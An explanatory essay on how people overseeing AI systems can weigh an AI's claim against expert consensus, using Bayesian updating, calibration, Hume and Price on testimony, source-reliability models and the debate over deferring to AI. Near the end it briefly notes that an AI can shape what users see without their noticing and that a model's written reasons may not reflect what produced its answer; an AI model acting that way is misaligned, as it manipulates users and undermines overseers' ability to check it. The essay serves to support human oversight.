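# How overseers should weigh AI claims that contradict expert consensus

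## What does an overseer have to decide when an AI contradicts the experts?

The exponential time hypothesis (ETH) states that every method of solving 3-SAT, a standard kind of logical puzzle, takes time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed it in 1999, and most specialists came to believe it. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) estimates that researchers derived hundreds if not thousands of further results from it. In October 2026, AI systems from OpenAI and Anthropic disproved the hypothesis. Earlier that month, OpenAI had released 722 manuscripts of AI-written mathematics and withdrawn three of them within a day because of errors, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

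An *overseer* is a person or institution, such as a journal editor or a water company, that must decide whether to believe or act on an AI system's claims. The decision is hardest for a *contrarian claim*, which is likely according to the AI but unlikely according to expert consensus (the view of most qualified people in the field). An overseer who dismissed every contrarian claim would have been wrong about ETH, but one who accepted every AI claim would have taken three faulty manuscripts for sound ones.

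A *credence* is the probability that a person or system assigns to a claim. Suppose an overseer has shared the experts' 3% credence in a claim, and an AI then gives it 90%. The overseer has to decide whether to change their own credence, and by how much.

### Update, defer, or suspect the machine

The overseer can *update*, treating the AI's figure as one more piece of evidence and raising their own credence from 3% to perhaps 10% or 50%. They can *defer*, setting aside their own reasons and adopting the AI's 90%. Or they can treat the claim as a *red flag*, a sign that the system may have gone wrong, and so trust it less and investigate.

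Updating on the AI's claim and deferring to the experts partly conflict, because each sets the overseer's credence in the claim and the overseer can hold only one credence at a time. Treating the contradiction as a red flag is a judgment about the condition of the AI system, so it is compatible with either. An overseer can go from 3% to 15% on the claim and order an audit of the system the same afternoon without inconsistency. Suppose a bookkeeper with a good record reports that half the firm's cash has vanished. The owner counts the cash and also starts to wonder about the bookkeeper, because the report makes it more probable both that the cash is gone and that something is wrong with the bookkeeper, and the owner doesn't yet know which is true.

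Deference and suspicion are harder to combine, since a reason to distrust a source is a reason not to adopt its credence. But people do scrutinize some claims and take others on trust. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow says he assumes that a new proof is wrong until something convinces him otherwise. He also admits that he gave up on fully understanding several famous proofs in his field, and accepted them on the word of their authors and of other people who, he hopes, had read them.

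### Believing a claim and acting on it

Much of the apparent conflict between the three responses comes from treating what to believe and what to do as the same question. The evidence should determine how confident the overseer is in the claim, but the right action also depends on how much harm a mistake would do and whether the overseer can safely wait. Neither of those affects whether the claim is true.

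Suppose the AI claims that a certain water main will burst this winter. A burst would cost €1 million. Replacing the main beforehand costs €800,000 and prevents the burst. Digging down to look costs €10,000 and shows for certain whether the main is failing. The overseer's credence in the claim after hearing the AI is *p*.

- Replacing the main at once gains *p* × €1,000,000 − €800,000 on average, which is positive only if *p* is above 80%.
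- Digging first, and replacing only if the main is bad, gains *p* × €200,000 − €10,000, which is positive whenever *p* is above 5%.

An overseer who accepts the experts' estimate of 3% should leave the main alone, while one who has updated to 20% should dig. An overseer who fully accepts the AI's estimate of 90% should also dig, because digging first gains €170,000 on average, compared with €100,000 for immediate replacement. Replacing the main without inspecting it first is the better choice only if the probability is above 98.75%. The overseers at 20% and 90% should therefore give the same order, even though they disagree widely about how far to trust the AI.

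That agreement depends on having time to dig. If frost is so close that the crew can only do the replacement or nothing, the overseer at 20% does nothing and the overseer at 90% spends €800,000, so the decision depends on how much the overseer believes the AI. The AI's opinion would make no difference if the dig cost only €1,000, because the experts' own 3% would be enough to justify digging.

The refutation of ETH quickly changed what people believed but required almost no change in what they did. The week it was announced, Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that he had not verified the proof himself but that it was safe to treat the hypothesis as refuted. Yet a company that sells 3-SAT solutions has no reason to change its software. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) calculates, in a simplified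 model, that algorithms of this design bring no gain on general 3-SAT below about 2^6000 variables, more than any computer could ever store. Waiting for further review also does little harm. Impagliazzo and Paturi themselves joined the effort to understand the result, and 许 (2026), in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*, reported plans for an online review meeting by the end of the year and another in person in 2027.

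### The AI's figure

When a language model writes "90%", it generates the figure by the same process as the words around it, not by reading off an internal measurement. The probabilities it computes as it runs are for the next word or fragment of a word. The chance that it will write "90" after a given question differs from the chance that the claim is true. Training also affects which figures a model tends to write, and rewording the question can change the answer.

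To interpret the system's stated probability, an overseer needs to know its *calibration*, which is how closely its stated probabilities match how often such claims prove true. Suppose someone checks 200 claims to which the system attached 90%. If 180 were true, the system is well calibrated at that level. If only 120 were, the overseer can still use the figure, but should read "90%" as roughly 60%. That correction may not hold for claims that contradict expert consensus, because they are unusual and the sample might include only three of them.

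Human figures need the same treatment. Slate Star Codex describes an experiment in which people had to give a range for how many numbers were in the Boston phone book, wide enough to be right 98% of the time. They missed 40% of the time instead of 2%. Few people know much about phone books, so this may exaggerate how badly specialists do in their own fields. Still, the experts' 3% is also a human estimate, and it could correspond to a real frequency of 10% or of one in a thousand.

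For some questions, there are forecasts from people whose past predictions have been scored. A *superforecaster* is someone whose past scores are among the best for predicting world events. A *prediction market* is an exchange where people trade contracts on future events, at prices that can be read as probabilities. If a contract that pays €1 when the event happens trades at 3 cents, the traders put the chance at about 3%. This reading is approximate because fees and thin trading distort prices, especially for unlikely events. When an AI contradicts a well-tested group of forecasters, the evidence against it is stronger than when it contradicts a survey of people whose predictions have never been scored.

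### How much weight a consensus deserves

Ten experts' estimates of the chance that a claim is true can average 3% because all ten think 3%, or because nine think 1% and the tenth, who has worked on exactly this question, thinks 21%. Something like this happened with P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Nearly everyone in the field expects the answer to be no, but the complexity theorist Ryan Williams gave yes a 20% chance in his published estimates. Fortnow, in Computational Complexity (2018), considered that nearly 20 points too high.

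People also report probabilities that differ from what they believe. *guessing again* (2011), a post on theoretical computer science, quotes a story about physicists who were asked for the probability that quantum chromodynamics (QCD), a theory of the strong nuclear force, was right. None went above 5%, though all of them were working on QCD. The storyteller thinks they wanted to look hard-nosed. An overseer who took the 5% at face value would have thought the consensus was against the theory when it was in favour.

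Sometimes there is no consensus to contradict. The blog Planned Obsolescence compares science to a court, whose strict rules of admission exclude some informative evidence. Svante Arrhenius estimated the warming effect of human carbon dioxide emissions in 1896, and something like a scientific consensus formed perhaps eighty years later. During those decades, science had not established the effect, but that did not justify putting its probability at 3%. An AI that asserts an unestablished claim may likewise be ahead of the experts rather than in disagreement with them.

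When a real consensus exists, its weight depends a good deal on whether the experts reached it independently. Suppose five findings are each three times as probable if the consensus is right as if it is wrong. If the findings are independent, the factors multiply and favour the consensus by 3⁵, or 243 to 1. If all five come from one dataset, the ratio is much closer to 3 to 1.

Gasarch wrote down his reasons for believing the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) about two years before it was disproved, and published them unaltered afterward in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). He gave two reasons of any weight for ETH and two similar conjectures about the speed of algorithms: many people had tried and failed to find a faster method, and it was his opinion. For P ≠ NP he had a further reason, which he found more compelling, that a fast algorithm for one central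 problem would yield fast algorithms for every problem in the class NP. He regretted having nothing as strong for the other three conjectures. AI systems have since refuted all three, while P versus NP remains open, as Cook (2026) points out in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*. Four cases are too few to prove a rule. But failed attempts are weaker evidence than the number of people who tried would suggest, since forty people who try the same dozen techniques supply closer to a dozen pieces of evidence than forty.

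Fast feedback matters too. A weather forecaster who gives a 90% chance of rain learns by the next evening whether it rained, and gets this feedback hundreds of times a year. Complexity theorists had nothing similar. In *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016), Fortnow wrote that nobody could be completely confident in assumptions like the strong exponential time hypothesis, a stronger form of ETH, but that a disproof in the near future was unlikely. Both judgements were sensible, but ten years passed before there was any verdict on the assumption itself.

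An overseer also has to decide whether anyone has seriously looked for evidence that the consensus is wrong. An AI system recently found a counterexample to an old conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who reviewed the model's full output, is quoted in *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic's latest headlines* as observing that those who had worked on the problem mostly shared Erdős's belief that the conjecture was true, and so spent their effort trying to prove it. Their agreement was weak evidence that no counterexample existed, because few of them had looked for one. *guessing again* recommends working on both sides of every hard question, and P versus NP has had at least some of that. Dick Lipton, whom Aaronson calls an accomplished complexity theorist in *The Scientific Case for P≠NP*, publicly argues for agnosticism. A consensus that has held for years despite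 such dissent is stronger evidence than a unanimous one that nobody has questioned.

### Theorems, conjectures, guidelines and forecasts

The same 3% against 90% calls for different handling depending on what kind of statement is in dispute.

If experts reject a claim because a theorem rules it out, a 3% chance that the claim is right is usually far too generous. Mathematics has a formal notion of proof that can justify a statement beyond any doubt, as Gowers (2023) puts it, although a typical research article contains only a blueprint detailed enough to convince experts that a formal proof exists. Software such as Lean closes that gap by verifying every step. Gasarch notes in Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026) that people then only have to check whether the statement in the computer's language is the one they meant. An AI that contradicts an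 established theorem should give the overseer a counterexample or identify the faulty line of the old proof. If it can do neither, that is evidence about the AI's reliability.

Experts can feel as sure of a widely believed conjecture as they do of an established result. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls colleagues who over the decades expressed extreme confidence that the exponent of matrix multiplication, a measure of how fast computers can multiply large tables of numbers, equals 2. In November 2026 an OpenAI model proved that it is 9/4. An AI's claim about a conjecture can come with a proof, an advantage overseers rarely have elsewhere. Once someone has checked the proof, the overseer no longer needs to decide how far to trust the AI.

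A clinical guideline is harder to compare with a credence, because it is a recommendation. A medical panel may recommend a cheap and harmless treatment while thinking it only 60% likely to help. If an AI then advises doctors to stop prescribing it, that advice may rest on a lower estimate than 60% or on a different weighting of cost and inconvenience. Only a different estimate is a disagreement between credences, so the overseer first has to separate the factual claim from the recommendation. They should also check when the guideline was published, because panels revise their guidelines every few years, and an AI that draws on newer trials may contradict the guideline but agree with the panel's current view.

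Nothing an AI can show today will settle whether its forecast is right, and even the outcome is only partial evidence, since events that deserve a 3% probability still happen about three times in a hundred. Gasarch's record on the Unique Games Conjecture, another central assumption of his field, shows how hard forecasts can be to score. In 2006 he expected a proof by 2011, and was wrong. In 2016 he expected one by 2026, and was right. Early in 2026 he expected one by 2046, and an AI proved it that same year, so he was technically right again, though by his own account he had been thinking of ten to twenty years. An overseer weighing a single forecast of 90% against the experts' 3% may have little to go on besides the arguments on each side and how often each source has been right before.

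## How far should one surprising claim move a belief?

An AI's assertion is an event. An overseer can estimate how probable that event was if the claim is true, and how probable it was if the claim is false. The first probability divided by the second is the *likelihood ratio*. Bayes' rule, the theorem of probability that governs updating on evidence, is simplest in terms of odds:

odds after the assertion = odds before the assertion × likelihood ratio

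The experts' 3% is equivalent to odds of 3 to 97. Suppose the AI had an 80% chance of asserting this claim if it were true and a 5% chance if it were false. The assertion is then 16 times as likely if the claim is true, so the overseer should multiply the odds by 16. The new odds are 48 to 97, which is a probability of 48/145, or about 33%. That is eleven times the experts' figure, but the overseer should still think the claim is probably false.

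Raising a belief from 3% to above 50% takes a likelihood ratio of more than 97/3, or about 32. Reaching the AI's own 90% takes a ratio of 291, so an overseer who adopts that figure is assuming the AI would almost never make this claim if it were false. Much weaker evidence can still justify acting. In the water main example, digging was worthwhile above 5%, and a ratio of about 1.7 raises the probability from 3% to that threshold.

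The AI's stated 90% doesn't enter the calculation directly. If an AI attached 90% to every claim, true or false, its likelihood ratio would be 1, and its claims shouldn't change anyone's beliefs. Bayes' rule doesn't help find the ratio either. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) identifies one axiom of the standard Bayesian model, Homogeneity, as expressing complete trust in the source, and works out what form updating takes without it. People have debated how to treat less trusted sources for much longer, and the classic dispute was about miracles.

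### Hume's maxim and Price's lottery

In "Of Miracles" (1748), David Hume argued that a wise person "proportions his belief to the evidence". Experience teaches us to trust witnesses, who have usually turned out to be right, and to trust the laws of nature, to which we have seen no exceptions. When a witness reports that a dead man came back to life, these two bodies of experience conflict, and the stronger should prevail. Hume's maxim was that testimony can establish a miracle only if it would be even more miraculous for the testimony to be false.

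The maxim works well in some cases. *Weighing Up Hume's 'Of Miracles'* (Millican, 2025) applies it to a medical test that is right 99.9% of the time, for a genetic condition that affects one person in a million. A wrong result is far more probable than the condition, so a patient who tests positive should not believe the result. Out of a billion people, the test would correctly identify 999 and wrongly alarm 999,999, so the patient has about a 1 in 1,002 chance of having the condition. Most people would be much more frightened than those odds justify, because they would neglect how rare the condition is. Psychologists now call this error the base-rate fallacy, and Millican credits Hume with having seen it.

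Richard Price, the minister who arranged the posthumous publication of Thomas Bayes's essay on probability, replied to Hume in a 1767 dissertation, which the philosopher John Earman reprints in *Hume's Abject Failure* (2000). Price pointed out that people rightly believe reports of improbable events all the time. Suppose a newspaper that is right two times in three reports that a woman has had triplets and that lightning has killed a man. A reader who rejected every such story because newspaper errors are more common than triplets would be wrong about two thirds of them. Similarly, nobody doubts a report that number 1500 came up first in a lottery, though the odds against it were enormous.

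Millican works through the lottery example with numbers. A newspaper clerk records the winning number out of 1,000, gets it right 99% of the time, and otherwise writes down one of the other numbers at random. If the newspaper reports that ticket 718 has won, the ticket's owner can be 99% confident that the report is true, although under Hume's maxim the owner should not believe it, since the chance of an error (1%) is greater than the chance that 718 would win (0.1%). For the report to be false, another ticket must have won, and the clerk must have made an error and written 718 out of the 999 wrong numbers. The probability of all that is 0.001%, against 0.099% for a true report that 718 won.

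The test and the lottery differ in how many wrong answers are possible. Pierre-Simon Laplace showed in 1814 why this matters, with an example that Earman works through. A witness who is wrong one time in ten reports that a white ball was drawn from an urn holding one white ball and 999 black ones. The chance that the ball was white is only 1 in 112, because the witness says "white" every time he is wrong about a black ball. If the same witness reports that number 79 was drawn in a lottery of 1,000 tickets, the chance that this is true is 90%. Drawing 79 had the same prior probability as drawing the white ball, 1 in 1,000, but the witness's mistakes in the lottery are spread over 999 numbers.

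Price missed this distinction. He thought that an honest witness who errs one time in ten gives odds of nine to one to whatever the witness reports, even a black ball drawn from a heap with 99 white ones. The probability that the ball was black is actually about 1 in 12. But he saw that a motive can undo the lottery result. If a group of people had bet on a number and someone who knew about the bet announced that it had won, Price wrote, they would doubt the report, but they would believe a stranger who had never heard of the bet. The stranger is more credible because a false report from a stranger could have named any number, while one from someone who knew about the bet would probably have named the group's number.

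### What survives of Hume's argument

Earman makes two main charges against Hume. The first is that Hume gave any law with no observed exceptions a probability of 1, and so gave a violation of it a probability of zero. Zero times any likelihood ratio is still zero, so no evidence could overturn a supposed law of nature, and a physicist could never discover an exception to the conservation of energy. The second is that Hume's maxim, read more charitably, is a tautology, because it then means that testimony makes a miracle credible only if it makes the miracle more probable than not.

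Millican (2013), in *Earman on Hume on Miracles*, answers the first charge with a letter in which Hume called the proof against miracles "full and certain when taken alone". Earman quotes that phrase but leaves out the end of the sentence, where Hume added that such proofs come in degrees and that a stronger one overcomes a weaker. A proof that can be overcome does not give its conclusion a probability of 1. Against the second charge, Millican argues that Hume was comparing how often that kind of testimony is false in general with, separately, how improbable the event is without the testimony. That comparison is not trivial, since it gives the right answer for the medical test and the wrong one for the lottery.

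Millican seems to have the better case on how to read Hume. Fogelin (2003), in *A Defense of Hume on Miracles*, also argues that Hume's critics have misread him from the start. But these defences don't make the maxim work as a general rule, and Millican proposes a replacement. On his version, testimony can make an improbable event more likely than not only if a false report of *that specific event* would be even less probable than the event itself. The overseer then has to ask why anyone would make this particular claim if it were false. Hume discussed that question in the second half of his essay, where he described people's love of surprise and wonder and the temptation to lie for a holy cause.

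An expert consensus can be a weak reason to reject an AI's claim if all of its evidence comes from conditions unlike those the claim is about. Hume gives the example of an Indian prince who had never seen ice and refused to believe the first reports of frost. Hume thought the prince reasoned correctly. Price would have said that frost was different from the prince's experience but didn't contradict it, since he had never been anywhere cold enough for water to freeze. Earman adds that the prince must have seen steam condense and molten metal harden, which gave him some reason to think that water might turn solid too.

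### Do extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence?

People often credit Hume with the idea that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. Earman calls it a platitude and notes that an earlier writer, Peter Annet, had said much the same. The idea is correct in terms of odds. To reach 50%, a claim with a prior probability of 3% needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 32, and a claim with a prior of one in a million needs a ratio of about a million.

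But only the ratio has to be extraordinary. The clerk's report that 718 won is about 99,000 times as probable if 718 did win as if it didn't, even though it is just a phone call from a slightly careless person. In 1967 a 100-to-1 outsider called Foinavon won the Grand National, a British horse race, after a pile-up stopped the leading horses. Millican points out that a listener could reasonably believe a single BBC announcement of this, even if one such announcement in twenty contained a mistake. Conversely, forty confident pages from an AI are nearly worthless as evidence if it would have written the same pages whether or not the claim was true, because their ratio is then close to 1.

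The slogan also makes it easy to treat every unpopular claim as equally extraordinary. If experts give a claim a 3% chance of being true, an overseer who demands the evidence a one-in-a-million claim would need is asking for evidence about 30,000 times stronger than necessary.

### Updating on the claim and its source together

The calculations so far assume that the overseer knows how often the source is wrong. With an AI, the overseer is usually unsure of this error rate too, and the claim itself is evidence about it. The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann published a model of this situation in 2003. *Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) compares it with its main rival.

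The source is reliable with probability *r*. A reliable source asserts the claim if it is true and never asserts it if it is false. An unreliable source asserts it with probability *a*, whether it is true or not. Bovens and Hartmann assume that the source's reliability has no influence on whether the claim is true, and vice versa. Let *h* be the overseer's credence before the AI speaks. For *h* = 3%, *r* = 90% and *a* = 50%, these are the expected results over 10,000 occasions:

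| | Occasions | AI asserts the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable AI, true claim | 270 | 270 |
| Reliable AI, false claim | 8,730 | 0 |
| Unreliable AI, true claim | 30 | 15 |
| Unreliable AI, false claim | 970 | 485 |

The AI asserts the claim 770 times. The claim is true in 285 of those cases, so the overseer's credence should rise from 3% to 37%. The AI is reliable in 270 of them, so trust in it should fall from 90% to 35%. In general:

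credence in the claim = *h*(*r* + (1 − *r*)*a*) / (*hr* + (1 − *r*)*a*)

trust in the source = *hr* / (*hr* + (1 − *r*)*a*)

The overseer's beliefs about the claim and the source are now linked, as the firm owner's beliefs about the missing cash and the bookkeeper were. If a check shows that the claim is true, trust in the AI rises from 35% to 95% (270 out of 285). If the check shows that it is false, trust drops to zero, because in this model a reliable source never makes mistakes.

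The results depend heavily on *a*:

| *a* | Credence in the claim | Trust in the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 24% | 21% |
| 50% | 37% | 35% |
| 10% | 74% | 73% |
| 3% | 90% | 90% |
| 0.1% | 99.6% | 99.6% |

The last row is Price's stranger. An unreliable AI would almost never make this claim, so the AI's making it is good evidence that the AI is reliable and that the claim is true. By the second formula, trust rises whenever *a* is smaller than *h* and falls whenever *a* is larger. A surprising claim therefore counts against an AI only if the chance that a faulty AI would assert it is higher than the chance experts give it of being true.

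The figures in the last row are too optimistic for any real system, because even a good AI makes mistakes. Suppose a reliable AI wrongly asserts the claim 1% of the time when it is false, and fails to assert it 1% of the time when it is true. With *a* at 50%, the likelihood ratio falls from 19 to 16, which gives the 33% in the first example. With *a* at 0.1%, the overseer's credence reaches only 75%. Reducing *a* further hardly helps, because most of the remaining risk comes from a reliable AI's occasional mistakes.

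### What makes *a* large or small for an AI

To estimate *a*, the overseer has to ask how likely the AI would be to make this claim if it were no good on the question. On a yes-or-no question, that probability may well be one half or more, as with Laplace's urn. A faulty AI picking one compound out of 1,000 could name any of them, as in the lottery.

That holds only if the faulty AI's errors are spread out, and they may not be. An AI that reads the pressure in a water main in the wrong units might predict a burst for every pipe in the city, which would put *a* close to 100%. A question that hints at the desired answer raises *a* in the same way as Price's bet. A popular fringe theory does too, if the AI has read thousands of pages in favour of it. The overseer can test for some of this by rewording the question to hint at the opposite answer. If the AI then asserts the opposite, its first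 answer was weak evidence.

Selection can make *a* much larger than it looks. Suppose a faulty AI has only a 0.1% chance of producing a certain claim in one run, but a research team runs it 1,000 times and shows the overseer the most striking result. If the runs are independent, the claim has a 63% chance of turning up at least once. An overseer who thinks the team ran the AI once would become over 99% confident in the claim, when the right figure is about 32%. Before reacting to a remarkable claim, an overseer should therefore ask how many other results were discarded.

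Detail alone doesn't make a claim more credible, even though a detailed claim can seem harder to produce by accident. Suppose the main has 30 equally vulnerable joints and the AI predicts that joint 14 will fail. A faulty AI that picks joints at random is 30 times less likely to name joint 14 than to predict a failure somewhere, but a failure at joint 14 is also 30 times less likely than a failure somewhere. The two effects roughly cancel, so trust in the AI still falls to 35%. Detail helps if the overseer can check it. A valid proof is the extreme case, since a faulty AI can't produce one for a false claim.

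Asking the same AI again may add nothing. If an unreliable AI made a new random guess each time, a second assertion would raise the overseer's credence from 37% to 53%, but if it repeats its first answer, the overseer should stay at 37%.

### Trust as a matter of degree

Bovens and Hartmann treat a source as either reliable or unreliable. The philosopher Erik Olsson's model instead treats reliability as a rate from 0% to 100%, about which the overseer is uncertain. *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust* (2019) describes how the overseer uses the average of the possible rates to update on the claim, then shifts weight toward the rates that fit the claim best.

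With an average of 90%, the likelihood ratio is 90/10, or 9, and the overseer's belief in the claim rises from 3% to 22%. How far trust falls depends on how firm it was. If the 90% carries the weight of about ten earlier cases, trust falls to 84%. With the weight of about a hundred, it falls only to 89%. In the switch model, the same claim lowered trust from 90% to 35%. That model fits an overseer who suspects a specific breakdown, such as a corrupted data feed, while Olsson's fits one who is gradually learning how good a working system is. A real overseer may be doing both. Estimating the rate from past cases is a separate problem.

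Olsson's model also allows for a source that is wrong more often than right. If the source is right 30% of the time on average, an assertion lowers the overseer's credence from 3% to 1.3%. In Bovens and Hartmann's basic model, an assertion can never count against a claim, because the worst possible source answers at random.

In both models, the overseer judges the source by whether it agrees with what the overseer already believes, so if the experts are wrong, an accurate AI loses trust when it correctly contradicts them. Merdes and colleagues simulated both models and concluded that neither solves this bootstrapping problem. They also found that an overseer who keeps a running estimate of trust can reach different conclusions from the same reports in a different order. This happens if the overseer ignores that, after the first report, beliefs about the claim and about the source depend on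 each other. The overseer can avoid the problem by remembering every report and redoing the whole calculation each time. Merdes and colleagues consider that unrealistic for people, though an institution that logs an AI's claims could do it.

Two overseers' beliefs can also diverge on the same evidence without either making a reasoning mistake. *The role of source reliability in belief polarisation*, by Henderson and Gebharter, shows that different initial trust in the sources is enough. Suppose two people are each 50% confident in a claim, then an AI asserts it and a panel of experts independently denies it. One person gives the AI a 90% chance of being reliable and the panel 50%, and the other does the reverse. In Bovens and Hartmann's model with *a* at 50%, the first ends up 86% confident in the claim and the second 14%.

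### Do people reason this way?

People seem to revise their beliefs about a claim and its source together, at least roughly. In *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018) asked people to rate, from 0 to 10, claims such as that valium is one of the best remedies for a severe cough. They then told each participant who had made the claim, for example a clinical nurse specialist or a drug addict, and asked for a new rating. A reliable source raised the rating by 1.84 points on average, and an unreliable one lowered it by 0.72. A second group rated the source before and after learning of the claim. An expected claim raised the source's rating by 0.45 points, and an unexpected one lowered it by 1.12.

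The last result, the loss of trust after an unexpected claim, matters most for an overseer but is the least secure. When Collins and colleagues repeated the experiments with other participants, the loss shrank to 0.2 points, and they could not tell from the data whether it was real. The other three effects replicated. The ratings also show only the direction in which people moved, not whether they moved as far as Bayes' rule requires.

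The drug addict's endorsement made people believe the claim less, which fits Olsson's model but not Bovens and Hartmann's. But some participants may have wondered why no better source was recommending valium, which would be a different inference. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch found support for Bovens and Hartmann's model in a study of sources that were either independent or shared a background, so the experiments don't clearly favour either model.

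### Evidence that the AI and the experts share

The likelihood ratio has to measure what the AI's assertion adds to the evidence the overseer has already counted. Suppose engineers gave a water main a 0.2% chance of bursting, then raised their estimate to 3% when an acoustic sensor gave an alarm that is 16 times as likely if the main is failing as if it isn't. Now an AI that has seen only the same sensor log asserts that the main will burst. An overseer who multiplies the odds by 16 again will reach 33%, but will have counted one alarm twice. If the AI's assertion only reflects the alarm, the ratio is 1 and the estimate should stay at 3%.

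If the AI also has data on soil movement that the engineers have not seen, and those data are four times as probable if the main is failing, the overseer should raise the estimated probability of failure to 11%. The overseer should therefore ask the AI what it knows that the engineers don't. Merdes and colleagues draw a related distinction between a doctor who says that a patient has a disease and one who passes on a blood test result. If an AI passes on a result that the experts already have, the overseer should not count it again, however accurately the AI reports it.

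The same problem arises when several AIs agree. Charles Babbage argued in 1838 that enough independent witnesses could establish any miracle. Earman shows that the witnesses don't need to be reliable in the ordinary sense, as long as each is more likely to report the event if it happened than if it didn't. Suppose an AI asserts true claims 80% of the time and false ones 60% of the time. One such AI would raise the overseer's belief from 3% to just under 4%, but thirteen independent ones would raise it past 50%. Millican objects that the witnesses must also be *known* to be independent. *Coherence, Belief Expansion and Bayesian Networks* defines independent sources as ones that respond only to the facts they report on, not to other sources' reports. Thirteen AIs that learned from the same web pages may not meet that condition, just as five findings from one dataset don't.

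An AI's dissent can be informative even when it has the same evidence as the experts, because they may not have drawn every conclusion the evidence supports. A new argument refuted ETH without any new observations. Bayes' rule in its usual form assumes that a reasoner has worked out all the consequences of what they know, which no panel of engineers has done with a sensor log. If the AI has found a pattern in the log that the engineers missed, the overseer can show it to them and see whether their estimate is still 3%.

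## Should an overseer ever replace their own judgement with the AI's?

An overseer who follows Bayes' rule weighs the AI's assertion alongside everything else they know. Some philosophers instead defend *preemptionism*, the view that once a layperson has found a genuine authority, the authority's verdict should replace the layperson's own reasons for and against a claim. On the rival *total evidence view*, the verdict is one reason among others, though it may be by far the strongest.

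Linda Zagzebski developed preemptionism about beliefs from Joseph Raz's theory of political authority. Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, explains the idea with Zagzebski's example of a red light. A late driver who accepts the law's authority still knows they are late, but stops without weighing that against the law. *Epistemic Authority*, a review of Zagzebski's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, notes that an authority can be an object or even a strategy, as well as a person.

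### The argument from track records

Raz argued that partial deference is less accurate than full deference. Suppose an AI and an overseer answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions. The AI gets 90 right and the overseer 70, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree on about 34 questions, and the AI will be right on 27 of those. An overseer who gives the AI's answers extra weight, but still overrules it in a random half of the disagreements, will get 80 right, compared with 90 for one who always adopts the AI's answer.

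Zagzebski also draws evidence from experiments in which subjects predict whether a light will flash green or red. The light flashes green 75% of the time. Rats choose green every time, so they are right 75% of the time. People tend to guess green on about 75% of the trials, which makes them right only 62.5% of the time.

Lackey replies that an overseer could weigh their own reasons every time and still always follow the AI, because its word always outweighs them. She also thinks some policies are better than always following, such as following the authority except when its claim is highly doubtful. Suppose the overseer rejects the AI's answer in only five of the 34 disagreements, the ones where it looks absurd, and is right in four of them. Their score rises to 93. If they are right in only one of the five, it falls to 87. Rejecting answers that look absurd raises the score only if the overseer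 is right more than half the time when they do so.

### When an authority says something outrageous

Zagzebski considers a doctor who tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour for life. She says the patient can refuse because they trust their belief about the pills more than their belief that the doctor is an authority, so the doctor stops being an authority for them. Lackey objects that preemptionism rules out weighing those two beliefs against each other. Zagzebski's reply also protects only people who notice that something is wrong. Members of a cult may examine their leader's claims as conscientiously as they can and find nothing outrageous, because the leader taught them the beliefs they are checking against. On the total evidence view, the patient can refuse because what they already know about pills outweighs one doctor's word.

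In *Preemptive Authority*, Grundmann defends preemptionism but agrees that Zagzebski's reply fails. Someone who learns that a set of widgets is lit by red lamps can no longer treat the widgets' red look as evidence of their colour, however vivid it is. Similarly, a layperson can't use reasons that an authority has preempted as grounds to stop treating it as an authority.

His own case for preemption is that it avoids double counting, the mistake made by the overseer who counted one sensor alarm twice. A good expert has already considered the layperson's evidence, so a layperson who adds it again moves away from the best available estimate. This argument works only if the layperson has no evidence that the expert lacks, the expert is judging within their own field, and the evidence supports a single rational answer.

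The expert therefore preempts only reasons that belong to the field. The layperson can still use logic, other sciences and the opinions of other experts. The patient can refuse the pills because the patient would have heard of such prescriptions if other doctors wrote them. Grundmann examines eight outrageous claims and finds that only two can pass these checks, the one about the pills and a pastor's claim that women are morally inferior to men, and only in a community cut off from other experts. He accepts that believing the authority could be rational in such a community.

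That is a serious drawback, but Grundmann has a good reason for distrusting the sense of outrage. Experts' discoveries often clash with what laypeople believe. In the Monty Hall puzzle, a contestant picks one of three doors, hoping to find a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens a different door with no car behind it and offers to let the contestant switch to the remaining door. Switching raises the chance of winning from 1/3 to 2/3, yet about 85% of people keep their original door.

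This dispute matters less than one might expect when an AI contradicts a consensus, because even Grundmann lets a layperson use the fact that most experts reject a claim. Neither he nor Lackey would have the overseer adopt the AI's 90% and ignore the experts' 3%. They disagree about whether the overseer's own reading of the evidence should count. On Lackey's view, an overseer who has studied the engineers' sensor log and formed an opinion may give that opinion weight. Grundmann would reply that the engineers have already taken everything in the log into account.

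### Lange on deferring to AI

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, applies this debate to machines. An *artificial epistemic authority* is an AI system that has proved reliable in some domain and is better placed there than its user. *AI preemptionism* holds that its output should replace the user's own reasons. Lange sees the attraction, since AI systems in narrow fields don't tire and can improve faster than people do. But he argues that three familiar objections to preemptionism become stronger when the authority is an AI:

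- Any authority may overlook something the layperson knows. An AI's record of success tempts users to assume that it has already taken their reasons into account.
- Preemption can trap people in a community with bad authorities. An AI can shape what its users see without their noticing, and it may lack the hesitation and visible lapses that give away a poor human expert.
- A layperson who defers completely gives up their own grounds for a belief. A human expert can usually offer other grounds, but a doctor who defers to an opaque diagnostic system may get only the diagnosis.

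The complaints that an AI doesn't hesitate or give reasons apply more to image classifiers than to current language models, which will hedge and write out reasons at length. But the reasons a language model writes may not be what produced its answer.

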